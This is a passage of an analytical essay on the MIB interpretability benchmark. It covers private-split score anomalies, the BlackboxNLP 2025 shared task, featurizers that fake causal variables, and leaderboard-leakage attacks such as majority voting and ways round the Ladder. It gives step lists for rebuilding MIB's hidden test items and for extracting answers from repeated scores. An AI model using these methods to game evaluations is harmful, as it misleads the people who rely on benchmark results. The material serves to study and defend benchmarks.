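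Mueller and colleagues reported baseline scores on both test sets. Excluding random circuits, 73 of the 86 comparable CPR results differ by 0.10 or less between the two sets. For edge activation patching, a slow method that patches every connection one at a time, CPR for GPT-2 on indirect objects is 2.30 on the public items and 2.39 on the private ones. The larger differences on indirect objects go in both directions. EAP-IG-activations rises from 2.07 to 2.34 on Gemma and drops from 1.60 to 1.33 on Llama.

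The close agreement suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. It is not evidence that secrecy or the submission limit prevents overfitting. The baselines are published methods that nobody had adjusted over weeks of scored entries, so their public scores were not inflated.

The harder AI2 questions are the exception. All four edge attribution methods scored on them lose most of their CPR on the private items, while their CMD hardly changes.

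| Llama, harder AI2 questions | Public CPR | Private CPR | Public CMD | Private CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with average activations | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EAP with the altered input | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The CMD scores cast doubt on the explanation that the circuits work on public questions but fail on new ones, which is the kind of failure a private split is meant to detect. For any one set of circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, because faithfulness above and below 1 can cancel out in CPR but not in CMD. Circuits with a CPR of 0.31 must therefore have a CMD of at least 0.69. EAP-IG-inputs has a private CMD of 0.22, so the circuits behind that score must have a CPR of at least 0.78 on the same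 questions.

The two sets of circuits differ only in how they use the importance scores. Ranking the scores by absolute value evidently still identifies useful connections on the private questions. Only the circuits built from the highest positive scores do much worse there, falling almost to the level of random circuits for four methods. On the easier AI2 questions, which have the same format, CPR changes by no more than 0.01 for three of those four methods.

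The drop seems more likely to come from an error in calculating the private column than from overfitting. The paper includes no comment on the drop, which also appears in an earlier draft. The change history of mib-bench's *leaderboard*, the public code behind the website, includes a "Fix for ARC submissions", where ARC refers to the AI2 questions. The entry includes no description of the fault, so the fix may be unrelated to these numbers. Rerunning the circuits on the private questions would settle the matter, but that requires access to those questions.

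Another anomaly looks like a table error. On the multiple-choice task, EAP-IG-inputs has public CPR scores of 1.16 for Qwen, 1.64 for Gemma and 1.05 for Llama. Its private scores are 1.61, 1.05 and 0.95, respectively. The first two private scores closely match the public scores for Gemma and Llama, as if they had been shifted one column to the left. In the earlier draft, the method's public and private scores on this task differ by at most 0.02.

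### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP contest was the first organised test of MIB with outside methods. Four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for featurizers.

Philipp Mondorf's team combined existing circuit methods. One entry averaged the importance scores from three versions of EAP. Another used EAP-IG-inputs to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. The third, Hybrid-Ens, averaged all four sets of scores.

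Yaniv Nikankin's team, which included two of the contest's organisers, concentrated on how to choose connections after they had been scored. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. It then reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive scores and filled the rest with the connections that had the largest scores, ignoring sign. The discarded connections are a plausible source of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled their data. Nicolò Brunello's team scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections.

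*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* names no overall winner in the circuit track. Hybrid-Ens had the best CPR results and Nikankin's team the best CMD results. Hybrid-Ens had the highest CPR for GPT-2 on indirect objects, 2.43, compared with 2.30 for edge activation patching, the best baseline in the results table.

Every score in that table is labelled private, but the baseline rows are copies of MIB's public scores. All 72 baseline CPR figures match the public ones to the second decimal place. One is the 0.98 for EAP-IG-inputs on the harder AI2 questions, where the private figure is 0.31. On GPT-2, the private score of the edge activation patching baseline is 2.39. If the entrants' scores are private, as labelled, Hybrid-Ens leads that baseline by 0.04 instead of 0.13, and Mondorf's second-best entry, at 2.37, falls from just above the baseline to just below it.

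The mix-up doesn't favour the entrants everywhere. Replacing the public baselines with private ones changes the other main comparisons as follows.

| Task and model | Best entry | Best baseline as printed | Best baseline, private | Lead as printed | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 2.39 | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.73 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
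| Indirect objects, Gemma | 3.01 | 3.20 | 3.03 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Indirect objects, Llama | 2.39 | 2.08 | 2.04 | +0.31 | +0.35 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

The best entries still beat the baselines in four of these five pairings. But the corrections, which reach 0.17, are as large as some of the leads, and the tables give no margins of error. A lead of 0.04 could easily disappear on another set of 1,000 sentences.

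There was little room to improve on CMD, since the baselines already scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the indirect-object task for every model. Nikankin's team scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Its method did badly only on the multiple-choice task with Llama, where it scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09. No team submitted circuits for the harder AI2 questions, so the contest doesn't help explain the strange results there. The entries also have no scores on the model with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether better CPR or CMD came with more accurate circuits.

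In the featurizer track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS with non-linear functions. For Llama on RAVEL, the simpler version of their method raised average accuracy from 75 to 84 percent for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. These were the biggest gains in the track, and RAVEL is the one task for which the published split sizes show no separate private set. For the carry variable in the addition task, the same method scored 53 percent, one point below ordinary DAS. The organisers want further checks on such gains, since a flexible enough featurizer may find variables that the model doesn't contain.

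The leaderboard stayed open after the contest, but MIB scores also appear elsewhere. Wizwand's *circuit localization*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a method called GIM with a CPR of 2.52 on multiple choice and 2.36 on the easier AI2 questions. The best baselines in the MIB paper score 1.87 and 1.70 on the public versions of these tasks. The page doesn't show which split GIM was scored on, and anyone can compute a public score themselves, with unlimited attempts.

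## What can be kept secret when the model is public

Anyone can download the four language models that MIB uses for its main tasks, run them on any sentence and change their activations. An organiser can still hide the test inputs, the correct answers, or the random seed that a program used to generate the inputs. If the organiser also built the model, the model may contain a mechanism that nobody else knows about.

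| Secret | Cheating it blocks | How an entrant could reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Tuning on the test items, or scoring entries at home without limit | Find the collection the items came from and remove the public ones |
| Answers | Copying the right answers into an entry | Run the public model, label the inputs by hand, or work backwards from scores |
| Random seed | Generating the exact test cases in advance | Try seeds until the program reproduces a published item |
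| Built-in mechanism | Submitting a known circuit or rule, or adjusting a method until it finds that one | Read a description of the design, or analyse the model |

Hiding the answers achieves less in an interpretability benchmark than in an ordinary competition. Dana couldn't work out which patients came back to hospital, because only the hospital's records showed that. But a circuit's faithfulness depends on how the whole model behaves on the same pair of sentences, and anyone can run the whole model. A featurizer's expected answer comes from a short published program. In both cases, an entrant who has the inputs can calculate the answers. Detectors are an exception, because people decide which statements count as lies, and running the model doesn't reveal their labels.

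A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. A program that generates test items produces the same items from the same seed, so an organiser can publish the program and hide only the seed. A short seed is easy to find by trying every value. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second would get through them in 72 minutes. An attacker could only recognise the right seed by comparing the program's output with a published item from the same seed. An organiser can prevent this by generating the private items from a separate seed, chosen at random from a much larger range.

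An entrant can also discover a built-in mechanism by analysing the model, but that is exactly what an interpretability benchmark is supposed to reward.

### Reconstructing MIB's private split

MIB relies on hiding the inputs. Judging by the published sizes and descriptions of its data, the inputs seem better hidden for some tasks than for others. There is no evidence that any entrant has rebuilt the private split.

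The AI2 science questions look the easiest to recover. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, gives the size of the original public collection as 7,787 questions. MIB's four splits contain 5,197 easier questions and 2,590 harder ones, which also makes 7,787. MIB therefore seems to use the entire collection, with the original test files cut into a public half and a private half of equal size. An entrant could find the private half by subtraction:

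1. Download the original collection, including its answers.
2. Download MIB's public training, validation and test files. For the harder questions, all three are on the page for mib-bench's *arc_challenge*.
3. Delete every question that appears in both places.
4. Keep the rest, which should be the 1,188 easier and 586 harder private questions.

Matching totals don't prove that the questions are the same. The original collection includes some questions with three or five options, whereas MIB's format has four. If the organisers dropped or rewrote those questions, the subtraction would leave a few that aren't in the private split. The entrant would also lack the altered version of each question, in which Mueller and colleagues change the order of the options or replace the letters A to D with random ones, but could easily generate several such versions and average the results.

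An entrant with the reconstructed questions could score circuits on their own computer as often as they liked, bypassing the limit of two submissions a week. Outsiders could also use the questions to investigate why the baselines' CPR collapsed on the harder private questions.

Anyone can list the possible arithmetic items. Mueller and colleagues put pairs of numbers with up to two digits into six published templates, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", and got about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions. The public files contain 61,204 of these, which leaves about 14,000 candidates for the 2,000 private questions. However, using every pair from 1 to 99 in all six templates, with only positive answers for subtraction, would make nearly 88,000 questions, so the organisers must have left some out. An entrant who didn't know which ones would have about 27,000 candidates.

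That entrant wouldn't need to know which candidates are private. The file histories of mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition* and *arithmetic_subtraction* show that the organisers cut each public test set to 1,000 randomly selected examples. If they also chose the private questions at random, a circuit's average score on all the candidates would be close to its private score. And if they split the data by question rather than by pair of numbers, most private sums also appear in a public file with different wording.

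The loss of secrecy matters less for arithmetic than for the AI2 questions. A circuit that works on every two-digit sum hasn't overfitted to two-digit sums, because there are no others for it to fail on. A circuit could still overfit to the AI2 questions, because they are meant to represent school science in general, which has many more possible questions than the 7,787 in the collection.

MIB's multiple-choice questions use objects and colours from published data sets. A program picks three wrong colours from a set of 11 and puts the right one in a random position. If the right colour is one of those 11, each object has 2,880 possible questions. An entrant could list the likely objects but would need the random seed to reproduce the exact questions.

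Only the indirect-object split uses names, objects and templates that don't appear in any public file. Mueller and colleagues wrote these with ChatGPT and checked them by hand, so an entrant can't recover them by removing the public items from a source collection. The names can still be guessed to some extent, because they are common English first names that the models' tokenizers all encode as a single token. An entrant could run a list of popular names through those tokenizers, keep those that are single tokens, and discard the public ones. Guessing the private sentence templates would be much harder.

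### Models with a known mechanism

An organiser who wants to hide a mechanism must first build one into a model. InterpBench, the basis for MIB's model with a known circuit, does this by training a network to implement a small program written for a task. It assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, it copies a component's activation from one input to another and penalises the network unless its answer changes as the program's would. It also penalises the network if components outside the chosen circuit affect the answer.

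Edge activation patching has the highest CPR of the baselines for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, but its AUROC on MIB's model is only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random importance scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may be erratic because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. The two results also come from different networks, so they don't show that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong.

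The design of the circuit in MIB's model is public. It is a simplified version of one in the InterpBench paper, so an entrant could look up which connections to rank first. Training the model took only 70 hours on a single graphics processor, so an organiser could train a new one for each contest, release the weights and keep the list of connections private. Even then, a network forced to use a particular circuit may not resemble one that learned the task by itself. If researchers instead train the network normally, they don't know which circuit is correct.

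In a 2023 challenge, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper kept labelling rules secret rather than circuits. He invented two rules, trained a small network on each and published the networks. One network sorts images of handwritten digits into two groups. The other takes two whole numbers up to 113 and outputs 0 or 1. Entrants had to write the rule as a program and explain how the network carries it out. Casper and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offered to donate $750 to charity for the first solution to each.

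Casper didn't publish the labeling rules with the challenge, but almost everything else was open. The second network has only about 13,000 possible inputs, so anyone could run it on all of them, and Casper provided a picture of the correct labels. An entrant could therefore know every label without being able to state the rule that produced them. But a secret rule can be used only once, because the first published solution reveals it to everyone else.

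The challenge also shows that a hidden rule can differ from what a network does. The second network was right on 97.27 percent of the pairs it hadn't trained on, so a perfect description of the network would disagree with Casper's rule on some pairs. Casper allowed this mismatch deliberately, since networks in practical use seldom learn a simple, exact solution. But the mismatch makes automatic scoring difficult, and Casper reserved the final decision on entries for himself and possibly Nanda.

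NeuroMIB applies similar ideas to simulated recordings of groups of neurons. A program generates the activity from a known mechanism, and entrants must recover the underlying variables, the type of mechanism, the parts involved and the effects of interventions. NeuroMIB runs public and private phases on EvalAI and describes the causal information behind its data as hidden, so the answer key is apparently secret. How secure the key is depends on who can run the program. The recommended steps for entrants include "Generate". If this step lets them produce data with the same program as the private phase, only the seeds and settings for that phase remain secret.

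### How a featurizer can match any program

A featurizer can score well on inputs no entrant has seen and still give a false account of the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted featurizer can match any program for a task to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.

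The addition example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model never computes a carry. Its activation for 17 + 25 still differs from its activation for every other sum, so a sufficiently flexible featurizer can do the following:

1. It recognises the activation as 17 + 25.
2. It works out that 7 + 5 is at least ten and stores a 1 in a feature labelled "carry".
3. The organiser replaces the 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47.
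4. The inverse function converts the altered features back into an activation, but returns the one for 12 + 20.
5. The model answers 32, as the program requires.

The organiser would count this as a successful swap, even though all the reasoning about the carry happened in the featurizer and the model only added 12 and 20.

The proof shows only that such a featurizer exists, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. A featurizer that stored every sum separately would fail on new sums. Their experiments are more troubling because the featurizers were learned from examples and tested on held-out data. The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The program's single variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named.

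Featurizers built from neural networks reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model (410 million parameters), an eight-layer featurizer was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. All these explanations would have scored extremely well on a hidden test set of similar sentences.

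Sutter and colleagues then used different names in the training and test sentences, and test accuracy fell to a low level. MIB's indirect-object split also keeps the names separate, so it should expose featurizers that depend on particular names. This protection comes more from the unfamiliar names than from secrecy, since MIB's public test set also has its own names and would expose the same fault as long as entrants didn't train on it. The AI2 and arithmetic splits have no comparable separation between public and private items.

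The BlackboxNLP organisers cite this work when they caution about the contest's non-linear featurizers. They compare the problem to that of probes, which can memorise the relation they are supposed to detect. The results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* don't suggest that flexibility alone produced the gains. On RAVEL with Llama, the more flexible version of Hirlimann's method scored 83, 70 and 72 percent for continent, country and language, almost exactly the same as the simpler version. But neither version has been shown to find variables that the model uses.

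An organiser could respond by accepting only linear featurizers, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. Some evidence supports this restriction. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear featurizers rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it would if they were detecting something the model had learned. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers then knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Some smaller networks do represent causal variables non-linearly, though, so a linear-only rule could exclude some correct explanations.

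### A false carry in MIB's addition task

Requiring features to be linear doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a misleading linear feature in the same addition task and Llama model that MIB uses. It combines two unrelated directions in activation space. The first differs between sums with and without a carry, but the model doesn't use it to add, and the second changes the answer.

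In a made-up example, each activation consists of two numbers, d and s. The model ignores d, which is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one. It uses s to set the tens digit, so moving s from 0 to −1 lowers the answer by ten. The featurizer rewrites the two numbers as u = s + d and v = s − d, and the entrant claims that u is the carry.

| | d | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64, with a carry | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
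| 18 + 11, without a carry | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 27 + 64 after swapping u | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To convert back, the featurizer calculates s as half of u + v, which is now −1. The model's answer falls from 91 to 81, as the program predicts for 27 + 64 without a carry. The swap turns a difference in d, which the model ignores, into a change in s, which the model uses. Because this works for any sum with these values of d and s, testing on new sums will not reveal the trick.

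DAS, MIB's strongest baseline, normally allows only rotations. A rotation can link two directions but can't amplify a weak signal enough to cause a large change elsewhere. *Parasite Features* added a linear transformation of only two dimensions after the rotation and got much better results on held-out sums than with rotation alone. The paper also proves that rotations alone can produce misleading features, though under stricter conditions.

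High accuracy didn't show whether the feature was false, because the model might use a representation that a rotation can't isolate. The team therefore moved activations to many points on the two-dimensional plane the featurizer had found and recorded the model's answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For comparison, the team studied how another model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, which it is known to do. In that model, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the output.

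They also removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes. The model can evidently add without this feature. The test isn't conclusive, because other components can take over when one is disabled, and the drop was slightly larger than the usual variation between random planes. Combined with the right angle between the two directions, the result is still strong evidence against the carry explanation.

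This result undermines the MIB paper's expectation that beating its baselines would require genuine progress. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama and hoped that more complex featurizers might succeed. An entrant could now beat the baselines with a feature that the model doesn't use for addition, and the improvement would also appear on the private split.

Some researchers dispute that features of this kind are necessarily false. In an earlier exchange about a related effect, described in *Parasite Features*, Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors argued that a feature can be genuine even if it relies partly on directions that later parts of the model ignore. *Parasite Features* replies that the test is too permissive, because the same technique could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no theory of addition would predict.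 If the test supports a carry of seven as readily as a carry of ten, passing it is weak evidence for either.

### Scores above the whole model's

New inputs can't correct a flaw in the scoring rule. A circuit that copied the whole model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1. The highest baseline score, 3.20 for Gemma on indirect objects, falls only to 3.03 on the private sentences, which means that these circuits produce, on average across sizes, about three times the whole model's change in the logit gap.

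Overfitting can't explain this, because the private sentences use new names and templates. CPR rewards circuits for outperforming the model, whether the sentences are new or old. Mueller and colleagues set no upper limit on CPR because nobody knows the best possible value for a realistic network, and a cap would discard information.

### What held-out items rule out, and which controls could do more

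Hidden items remain useful because they catch explanations that only work on the examples used to find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives an example. A small network had to compare four lists of numbers, and the featurizer had to match it to a program that starts by copying the first list. When the featurizer trained on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on those examples was over 99 percent, which on its own would suggest that the program matched. In the main experiment, which used far more training data and tested on new inputs, accuracy stayed at around 50 percent, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question.

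A good score on a hidden test set therefore supports the claim that swapping a feature has the predicted effect on new items of the same kind. Checking whether the model uses this feature in its normal operation requires other tests. The two papers led by Sutter suggest several, some borrowed from earlier research on probes.

| Control | Warning sign | What the organiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the model | The model does the task as well as before | The uploaded featurizer |
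| Move activations across the feature's plane and record the answers | The direction that separates inputs is at right angles to the one that changes the output | The uploaded featurizer |
| Test on names absent from the training data | Accuracy collapses | Control over how the data is divided |
| Train the same featurizer on a model with random weights | Accuracy stays high | The entrant's training code |
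| Train it to find an arbitrary, meaningless variable | Accuracy stays high | The entrant's training code |
| Compare simple and complex featurizers | Only the complex ones succeed | The entrant's training code, or several entries |

The last comparison is the hardest to interpret because a complex featurizer may succeed either by creating the variable itself or by finding one that the model stores in a complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they note that research on probes never resolved the same question.

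MIB could add the first two controls without changing what entrants upload, since each entry already includes a trained featurizer and the features it supposedly uses. Removing those features and measuring the model's accuracy would take little extra computing. For the controls that involve retraining, MIB's organisers would also have to collect the program that trained the featurizer and run it on their own machines, with the cost and security problems of a contest that accepts code.

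## How repeated scoring leaks a hidden test set

Hiding the test items stops entrants from reading them, but every score an entrant receives still depends on those items. A single score reveals very little about them, but a hundred can be enough for an entrant to raise an entry's result well above its true quality.

### Sampling error

Even the first score is only an estimate, because the hidden items are a sample of all the items the organiser could have used. Suppose a detector would label 90 percent of all possible statements correctly. On n hidden statements, its score will typically miss 90 percent by about one standard error:

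standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy, here 0.9.

| Hidden items | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 586 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of a method's true accuracy, and about 95 percent fall within two. On 50 items, the size of MIB's private multiple-choice set, a method with a true accuracy of 90 percent could score 82 or 98 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

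The formula applies to scores that measure the fraction of correct answers, such as interchange intervention accuracy. Faithfulness is a ratio of logit gaps, so its error depends on how much those gaps vary between sentences. An organiser can estimate that error by rescoring the same circuit on many random resamples of the hidden items.

### The best of many entries

Ana, who built all her entries before seeing any score, still benefits from sampling error. Suppose she submits k detectors, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent. Some score a little higher and some a little lower, and she reports the highest. On average, the highest score exceeds 90 percent by at most about √(2 ln k) standard errors. If the detectors' errors are independent, the typical excess is somewhat below this limit.

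| Entries | Limit, in standard errors | Typical excess, in standard errors | Typical excess on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 points |
| 22 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 points |
| 104 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 points |

The excess grows slowly. A hundred times as many entries, from 10 to 1,000, only doubles it.

The same thing happens when the entries come from different teams, because the top team owes its rank partly to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with scores for 173 models. They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 points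 too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

The √(2 ln k) limit for 173 equally good models would be almost 6 points. The actual figure is much lower, probably because only a few models were close enough to the top to win by luck and because strong models tend to solve the same tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimated an excess of between 0.09 and 3.86 points. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce this excess, because it comes from the limited number of tasks.

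### Winning by majority vote

Ben, who reads each score before he builds his next entry, can do much better than Ana. The standard example comes from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, uses a slightly stronger version, which works as follows on a test with n yes/no items:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random, without looking at the items.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
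3. Invert every sheet that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet with 480 of 1,000 answers right becomes a sheet with 520 right.
4. For each item, take the answer that most of the sheets now give.
5. Submit the result.

A random answer sheet gets about half the items right. On average, its score differs from half by about 0.4√n items, or 12.6 when n is 1,000. Inverting every sheet that scores below half therefore raises the average to 512.6 right answers, which gives each sheet a 51.26 percent chance of being right on any given item.

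The vote turns many slight advantages into a large one. On each item, the right answer gets about 0.4k/√n more votes than half, while chance typically moves the count by √k/2 votes. Dividing the first number by the second gives an advantage of 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations. For small advantages, the normal curve converts each standard deviation into about 0.4 of extra probability, so

expected score ≈ 0.5 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

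At two submissions a week, an entrant can submit 104 sheets in a year. With k = 104 and n = 1,000, the square root of k/n is 0.32, and the final sheet should score about 60 percent on the hidden items. The best of the 104 random sheets would score about 54 percent. On new items, the final sheet would score 50 percent, because the entrant has learned nothing about the subject. The organiser would need about 4,200 hidden items to limit the attack's gain to five points.

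Only the final sheet depends on any scores. The entrant could write the other 104 before the contest opened.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 items and raised the score from 50 to about 80 percent within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt ran their version on 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the running leaderboard score. That score rose steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50 percent.

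Rounding the scores offers little protection unless it is very coarse. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that is about 3 percentage points. In 2015, Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places.

A leaderboard that shows only ranks can also leak the answers. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who submits a sheet of random answers from one, changes a single answer and submits the new sheet from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that item. By repeating this for each item, the entrant can eventually get every answer right.

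### What a circuit or featurizer can leak

The majority-vote attack doesn't work directly on MIB because it depends on setting the answer to each item separately. An entrant in the circuit track submits one list of connections that applies to every sentence, so adding a connection changes the model's behaviour on all of them. Inverting a bad circuit also fails, because the connections left out of it don't necessarily make a good one. An entrant can average the importance scores from several circuits, but the resulting circuit won't give the majority answer on each sentence.

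A hidden test set is more exposed when entries contain code. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapts the attack to programs that read each question and pass it to one of two language models. An arbitrary rule decides which model answers which question, so each program works like a random answer sheet, even if the entrant never sees the questions. MIB's featurizer track accepts Python code that chooses where to intervene in each sentence. In principle, an entrant could write code that picks a good position in sentences with an even number of letters and a useless one in the rest, then try many such rules. The organisers would probably notice if they read the code.

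For an ordinary circuit, the remaining leak comes from the entrant's choice of settings. A team might try several ways of averaging importance scores, or reserve different shares of the circuit for connections with positive scores, and keep the settings that score best on the private items. This is a weaker form of the overfitting seen with the lie detector, since each setting affects all the items at once.

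Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect for image and text classifiers. They trained each type of model with 30 random settings, then compared the model with the best test score to the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score added an average of about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 1.8 points on RTE, a much smaller set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The rankings hardly changed when every type of model was selected by test score. But the settings were chosen at random rather than in response to earlier scores, so Ben could probably gain more.

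### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to make a running leaderboard safe for adaptive querying. It displays a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best one so far. They describe it in terms of error, where lower is better. In terms of accuracy, it has these steps:

1. Choose a step size η, such as one percentage point, and start with a displayed score so low that any first entry will beat it.
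2. Receive an entry and calculate its score on the hidden items, without showing it to anyone.
3. If this score beats the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new displayed score.
4. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it was.
5. Show the entrant the displayed score and wait for the next entry.

With a step of one point, six entries might produce this:

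| Entry | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 80 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 80 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.4 | 81 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 81 |
| 6 | 83.1 | 83 |

The entrant can't tell that the second entry was better than the third. The majority vote depends on knowing which random sheets got slightly more than half the answers right. Once a lucky sheet has set a record, most later sheets fail to beat it, so the entrant never learns this about them.

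The proof counts the possible histories of feedback an entrant could receive. A displayed score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it rose, and to what value, describes the entire history. This limits the number of possible histories, and therefore the number of entries any given strategy could lead to. Someone who knew the strategy could list all those entries before the organiser drew the hidden items. The entrant can therefore overfit no more than someone picking the best entry from a long fixed list, which is Ana's situation.

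Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best entry so far. For k entries and n items, they prove that with a suitable step size this error is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt's error bound depends on the number of entries, k, only through a logarithm, so a thousand extra submissions make little difference. With ordinary scoring, the majority vote produces an error that grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), where n is the size of the test set, even if entrants fix all their entries in advance.

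The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 104 entries and 1,000 items, the full formula with the best choice of step limits the displayed score's error to about 33 points, with 95 percent confidence. Zheng estimates that limiting the error to one point would require about a million hidden items, and notes that an organiser with that much data might prefer to give it to entrants for training. But these are worst-case figures. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's displayed score stayed within the range expected from picking the best of many random sheets.

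### The test on Kaggle data

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step size automatically, for organisers who don't know which to choose. It compares the new entry with the current best item by item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If the two entries disagree on 400 of 1,000 items, the step is about 2 points. If they disagree on 40, it is about 0.6 points, because the two entries share most of their sampling error.

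They tested this version by rerunning 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 200 teams. The running leaderboard used 3,600 photos and the final ranking used 8,400. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle had. Among the top ten, it swapped sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and rearranged fifth to seventh place on the running leaderboard. These changes were too small to be statistically significant.

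There was hardly any overfitting in this contest, so the test can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting by real entrants. It does show that a leaderboard can withhold most of the scores without spoiling the ranking. Many of the differences between the leading entries were meaningless anyway. When Blum and Hardt used the final set's photos to compare the top submission on the running leaderboard with the next nine, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it.

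Zheng exploited a loophole in the automatic step by starting with a sheet of half yes and half no answers and swapping one yes with one no in each submission. Each swap changes only two answers, which shrinks the required improvement to about 1.4 items. If both changes are right, the score rises by two items and the Ladder displays the new score. The entrant keeps each successful swap and tries another.

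The Ladder also assumes that each person has one account. Zheng's version of the bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts would double the permitted error. An entrant who opened a new account for every submission would see every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

### Adding noise to the Ladder

Hardt's 2017 paper improves the guarantee with a randomised version called the Shaky Ladder. It adds random noise both when it compares a new entry with the record and when it displays a new score. The error bound falls from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal in practice, the difference looks like this:

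| Hidden items | Ladder | Shaky Ladder | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 points | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

Hardt also found a way to keep getting new scores from the original Ladder. An entrant who already knows the answers to some easy items deliberately answers many of them wrongly at first, then corrects a few more with each submission, while answering the harder items at random. The total keeps rising, so the Ladder keeps displaying new scores, and the entrant can use them to tell how well the random answers are doing.

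In simulations, noise about three times as large as the sampling error made the majority vote mostly ineffective. On 1,000 yes/no items, that noise would be nearly five points, enough to hide most of the differences that matter to entrants in a close contest.

### The step-forward attack

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, defeated the Ladder in a different way. Their attack applies to contests where entrants predict a number from many measurements, called features:

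1. Build a separate model from each feature and submit them one after another.
2. Find the last entry that changed the displayed score. Its feature must fit the hidden data unusually well, so keep it.
3. Build new models that combine the kept feature with each of the remaining ones, and submit those.
4. Keep the feature behind the last change again, and continue.

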